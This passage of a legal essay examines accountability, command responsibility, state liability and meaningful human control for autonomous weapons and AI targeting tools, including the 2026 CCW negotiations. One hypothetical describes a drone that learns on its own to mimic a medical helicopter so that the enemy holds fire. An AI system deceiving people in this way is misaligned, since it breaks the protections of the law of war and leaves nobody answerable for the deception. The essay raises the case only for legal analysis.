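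Bo accepts that the human gap exists but denies that it is inevitable, and doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. There are few statistics on how often people make targeting errors. Human and machine errors are also increasingly hard to separate. Bo cites a report by +972, an Israeli magazine, on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One of the report's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. If the target was a civilian, it is not obvious whether to count the mistake as the officer's or the software's.

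Bo also warns of the opposite danger, that courts will blame the wrong person. In some aviation cases, pilots were still held responsible for accidents even though automated systems had taken over much of the control of the flight. An officer with 20 seconds per target could be blamed in the same way. *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, a chapter on autonomous vehicles and weapons, bases its test on whether the programmer had control over the technology, which at least directs the court's attention to the right people.

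### Changing the law of guilt, or making states pay

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close the gap by adapting command responsibility to decision support systems, which they would treat as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to make sure the software was properly designed and tested, and step in when it went wrong. The discipline that normally follows a crime would fall on the people behind the software. Developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders, each for their own part of the system.

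This proposal is attractive because a commander can be guilty if they *should* have known about a crime, so a prosecutor would not need to prove intent. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. But they agree that software has no intent, which again raises the objection that the subordinate has committed no crime. A developer at a company also has no power to call off an attack, and usually none to punish anyone for it. Judges who overlooked these problems would come close to inventing a new crime and applying it to people who could not have known it existed.

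Their main example does not clearly need a new doctrine either. In late 2023 the Israeli army used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Scharf and Bazzy recount that officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool supplied a location, but people knew about the buildings and decided that the attack was worth it. The ordinary rule of proportionality governs whether that decision was lawful.

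Crootof argues that nobody should face criminal liability if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Reading the code afterwards might not reveal a culprit, since large teams write these programs and no single member knows the whole of one. Crootof proposes instead that states should be liable for "war torts", which are serious violations of IHL, whether or not any individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Domestic tort law developed partly in response to the Industrial Revolution, when useful but dangerous machines began to injure large numbers of strangers.

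States are already responsible for what their armed forces do, but only when it breaks a rule. If the officer at the market took every feasible precaution and the drone still hit the stall, the state might not have broken one. Crootof therefore argues for strict liability, under which the state would pay without proof of fault. This suits McFarland's account of control well, because the victims would not have to find out who chose the photographs or set the threshold. The state would have a financial reason to find out, and it can inspect the software and the test results.

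Human Rights Watch had rejected no-fault compensation a year earlier because it neither punishes anyone nor gives victims the sense that somebody has condemned what happened to them. That objection is strongest when somebody behaved badly, since otherwise it amounts to demanding a culprit who may not exist.

The greater weakness of war torts is that states would have to agree to them. Crootof admits that states have shown little interest in effective international tort law. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

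## Which objections are legal and which are technical

Critics who say that an autonomous weapon would break the law may be making a technical objection, that today's machines are not good enough, or a legal one, that no machine could lawfully do the job, however good it became. Better engineering could answer the technical objection, but only a change in the law, or a different reading of it, could answer the legal one. McFarland gives lawyers a criterion and a question for telling the two apart.

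### Where autonomy and the law meet

Under McFarland's criterion, a system raises a distinct legal problem only where its autonomy affects a decision that international humanitarian law (IHL) regulates. A highly autonomous cargo helicopter that finds its own way through mountains does not meet this criterion, because IHL does not regulate its choice of route. Nor does a hand-aimed mortar fired on a village, because the weapon has no autonomy, even though IHL heavily regulates the officer's decision to fire.

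McFarland's example of the overlap is a surveillance system that watches a large area and reports suspicious vehicles to a headquarters, where a commander can check its reports against other sources. If engineers connect the system directly to a weapon, the commander still has a duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, but no longer has a chance to do so. This problem can arise even if the surveillance software and the weapon are exactly the same as before.

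Diplomats have struggled to draw a similar line. In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without its operator stepping in. The GGE's draft from the previous December, *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording left the station out. The new wording might include any sensor that is merely capable of contributing to an attack, and states might then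 have to give it a weapons review.

McFarland's criterion would be simpler to apply to the weather station. Lawyers would ask whether its data determines anything that the commander has a duty to judge, and usually it does not.

### The qualifying question

The criterion of affecting a regulated decision is too broad on its own, because a bad target recognition program meets it. McFarland therefore also asks whether any legal objection would remain if the system performed as well as a non-autonomous one. If none would, the objection is to the present state of the technology.

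One objection to a drone might be that it confuses farmers carrying tools with fighters carrying rifles. This objection is technical because it would disappear if the drone could tell them apart as well as a soldier can. An army that knowingly sent the drone over farmland today would still be breaking the law, even if engineers might later fix the problem. But because the fault lies in this drone rather than in autonomy, a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons would need some other justification.

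The same answer applies to malfunctions, since ordinary missiles also go astray, but a fair test of whether a drone performs "as well as" a soldier has to include how its errors cluster and whether anyone can predict them. Suppose a soldier attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 100 attacks. A drone has the same average, but all its mistakes happen on the one day in 100 when the light makes its software misidentify every vehicle. If each made one attack a day, 100 soldiers would make about one mistake a day, while 100 drones would make none on 99 days and 100 on the other. A commander who knew about the light would have to ground the drones that day, and one who didn't might cause a massacre.

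A drone that sprayed sarin, a nerve agent, would be unlawful however well it chose its targets. The objection to it does not concern autonomy, because a soldier who fires a sarin shell violates the same ban. Anyone applying McFarland's question should therefore also ask whether the objection would apply if a person operated the weapon by hand. An objection is to autonomy itself only if it applies even when the machine performs as well as a person, but would not apply if a person operated the weapon.

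As with sarin, autonomy usually creates no legal difficulty in cases of perfidy. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting them to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief, as when a soldier pretends to surrender and then opens fire. A soldier who programs a robot to do this is as guilty of perfidy as one who does it in person. But suppose a drone learns from experience to approach slowly and low, like a medical helicopter, because the enemy then holds fire. Autonomy does create a legal difficulty here, because the definition of perfidy requires an intention to betray that no person had, and so may not cover what the drone did.

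McFarland's question sorts objections only under the law as it stands, and states can change the law for reasons unrelated to how well a weapon performs. The 1995 CCW protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, whether software or a soldier aims the beam. Inaccuracy was not the reason for the ban, since a soldier could have aimed such a laser only at enemy troops and complied fully with the rule of distinction. A lawyer who asked McFarland's question before 1995 would have found a much weaker legal objection to these lasers than one who asked it in 1996.

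### Whether judgement can be measured as performance

Proportionality is the hardest case because there is no fact about whether six civilian deaths would be excessive for the destruction of a radar, as there is about whether someone a drone identifies as a fighter is one. In its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Under that test, two reasonable officers may give different answers about the same attack.

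An army could still try to measure a program's performance, for example by giving 1,000 past attacks to a panel of experienced officers and counting how often the program agreed with them. If the program approved an attack that 95 officers in 100 would have refused, it would clearly be wrong. But the army would learn very little from cases where the officers split 60 to 40, because neither output would be an error. The army could identify a terrible program this way, but it could not show that a program had weighed anything.

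Whether that matters depends on what the law requires. If it requires only that attacks do not cause excessive harm, a program that always produced acceptable results would be enough. But some rules clearly require more than a good result. Suppose the officer in the warehouse example skips the drone flight that would have verified the target, attacks, and is right about the ammunition. The officer has hit a lawful target but has still broken the duty to take precautions.

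McFarland could reply that using a reliable program is itself a way of taking precautions, and often a better one than relying on a tired officer. This is a good reply where the duty is to verify facts. It is less convincing if the law requires a person to have considered the case, because even a reliable program would not meet that requirement. Under McFarland's question, an objection based on that requirement is legal only if the requirement exists, and the question does not help determine whether it does.

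McFarland cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), which appeared in the same journal as McFarland's article, in connection with a technical limit on what machines can do. Asaro does doubt that machines could apply the rules of international humanitarian law, but his main argument is that people have a duty not to delegate the power to start using lethal force. He argues that a person has to determine in each case that killing is legitimate.

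Asaro bases this duty partly on IHL, where he finds an implicit requirement for human judgement in the rules on distinction and proportionality, and partly on the human rights to life and due process. Due process entitles people to have a human being consider whether a rule fits their situation. Even a perfectly accurate drone would not provide that, so Asaro's main objection counts as legal under McFarland's test. A reader who knew the objection only from McFarland's citation would probably think it was technical.

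But Asaro's argument is stronger as a case for what the law should be than as an account of what it is. Soldiers do not hold hearings before they shoot, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. Asaro also recommended a treaty to establish the duty as an international norm, and a treaty would be less urgent if states already accepted the duty.

### Whether IHL already requires a human judgement

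The most detailed recent case that it does comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) is a revised version of a paper from October 2025. It starts from a point McFarland accepts, which is that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so people have to carry out their obligations. The ICRC also agrees that people always make the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, even though some supporters of these weapons describe the machine as deciding.

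The ICRC concludes from this that people must judge whether each attack is lawful in its particular context, and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Machines may do technical tasks that help. The judgement is difficult with an autonomous weapon because the user does not choose the particular target and probably will not know when or where the weapon will strike.

The ICRC's solution is to treat each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can assess it. The ICRC compares this with the CCW's rules on mines, which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

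Confining attacks to military objectives is manageable for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea, but much harder for a drone that spends a day looking for trucks. An army may requisition a civilian truck to carry troops to the front, but the truck is a military objective only during that use. A truck of the same model may be carrying a family out of town an hour later. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status rarely changes.

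The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A fighter may become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may also be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to raise it.

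Much of this would count as technical on McFarland's test. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations when used against people. A machine that recognised surrender as reliably as a soldier would weaken that argument considerably. The ICRC replies that judgements about status and intention can't be reduced to numbers for a programmer to put in a target profile. That reply is a prediction about machines, and progress in AI since 2016 has made it less likely to be right.

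The objection that people may not delegate the judgement is different because no improvement in the machine would resolve it. But the ICRC does not require a person to approve each strike, and accepts that a judgement at activation can be enough if the weapon is tightly limited. So the dispute with McFarland is about what the person has to judge. A commander may be confident that the software will correctly classify any truck that appears, without having a view about a particular truck. On McFarland's argument, this confidence can satisfy the law if the commander has good grounds for it. The ICRC accepts it only where the possible targets are so restricted that the commander has, in effect, already judged them.

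In his 2018 post for the ICRC blog, McFarland had called autonomous control a form of human control. He thought a commander could sometimes meet the duties of distinction and precaution by relying on an autonomous weapon, but that other attacks might require a great deal of direct human involvement. He defined meaningful human control as using whatever measures are necessary, "whether human or technical", to keep an operation within the commander's intentions and the law. That may or may not require somebody to supervise the weapon while it operates. Many of the campaigners who introduced the phrase in 2013 understood it to require a person to take part in each attack.

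A reader asked in the comments what was "meaningful" about control that works only if everything goes to plan. The reply was that lawyers should look at the combined effect of every form of control, including the software and any live commands, and that nobody had fully settled the definition.

McFarland recognised that people have other reasons for wanting a human involved. They may believe that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, that the public conscience would not accept it, or that leaders will start wars more readily if machines do the fighting. He suggested that if these arguments are persuasive, states should consider a separate requirement for a minimum level of human involvement, rather than presenting that involvement as part of control.

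This advice is useful because better software will not satisfy someone who objects on grounds of dignity, and engineers should not have to infer that objection from the word "control". But a reason for human involvement can be a legal one even if it is separate from control. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and appears in Additional Protocol I, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful. The ICRC leaves both the clause and the ethical arguments out of its paper, so its legal case does not depend on them.

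McFarland concludes in his 2020 book that IHL puts no "impenetrable barriers" in the way of states that want these weapons, which is compatible with much of what the ICRC argues. A barrier to the whole category would have to apply to both the ship's gun and the drone looking for trucks, and the ICRC does not claim that existing law prohibits both. It does say that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. McFarland's conclusion is therefore probably right about autonomous weapons as a class, but it does not settle whether a commander may lawfully send a particular one into a town.

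### What states agreed in November 2026

In its report of 4 September 2026, the GGE agreed for the first time on a set of elements for an international instrument. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented them a few days later. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the elements include a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict.

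The purpose clause affects how much control people must keep. If they must keep control *in order to* comply, a government can argue, as McFarland does, that the necessary amount depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The ICRC argues instead that human judgement is part of compliance itself, which would make it necessary however capable the weapon is. The elements as the chair described them are compatible with both readings.

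Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the chair moved the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft on existing duties to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That made it look more like a new rule. According to another United Nations transcript, after the experts agreed on their report, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

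The Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. After five days of talks that ended in the early hours of 21 November, the CCW's 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Every decision needed consensus, and some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

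The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed the result as a significant step. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, since states have agreed for the first time to write an instrument but have not agreed to make it binding.

They also have not settled whether IHL already requires human judgement in each attack. Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons IHL can forbid and which weapons states may only regulate. In August the ICRC (2026) had proposed two additions to the experts' draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature. If states made either rule binding, the answer to McFarland's question would change for the weapons it covered. Under the ban, an autonomous drone that targeted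 enemy fighters would be unlawful even if it recognised them perfectly, just as a blinding laser is unlawful now however accurately it is aimed.
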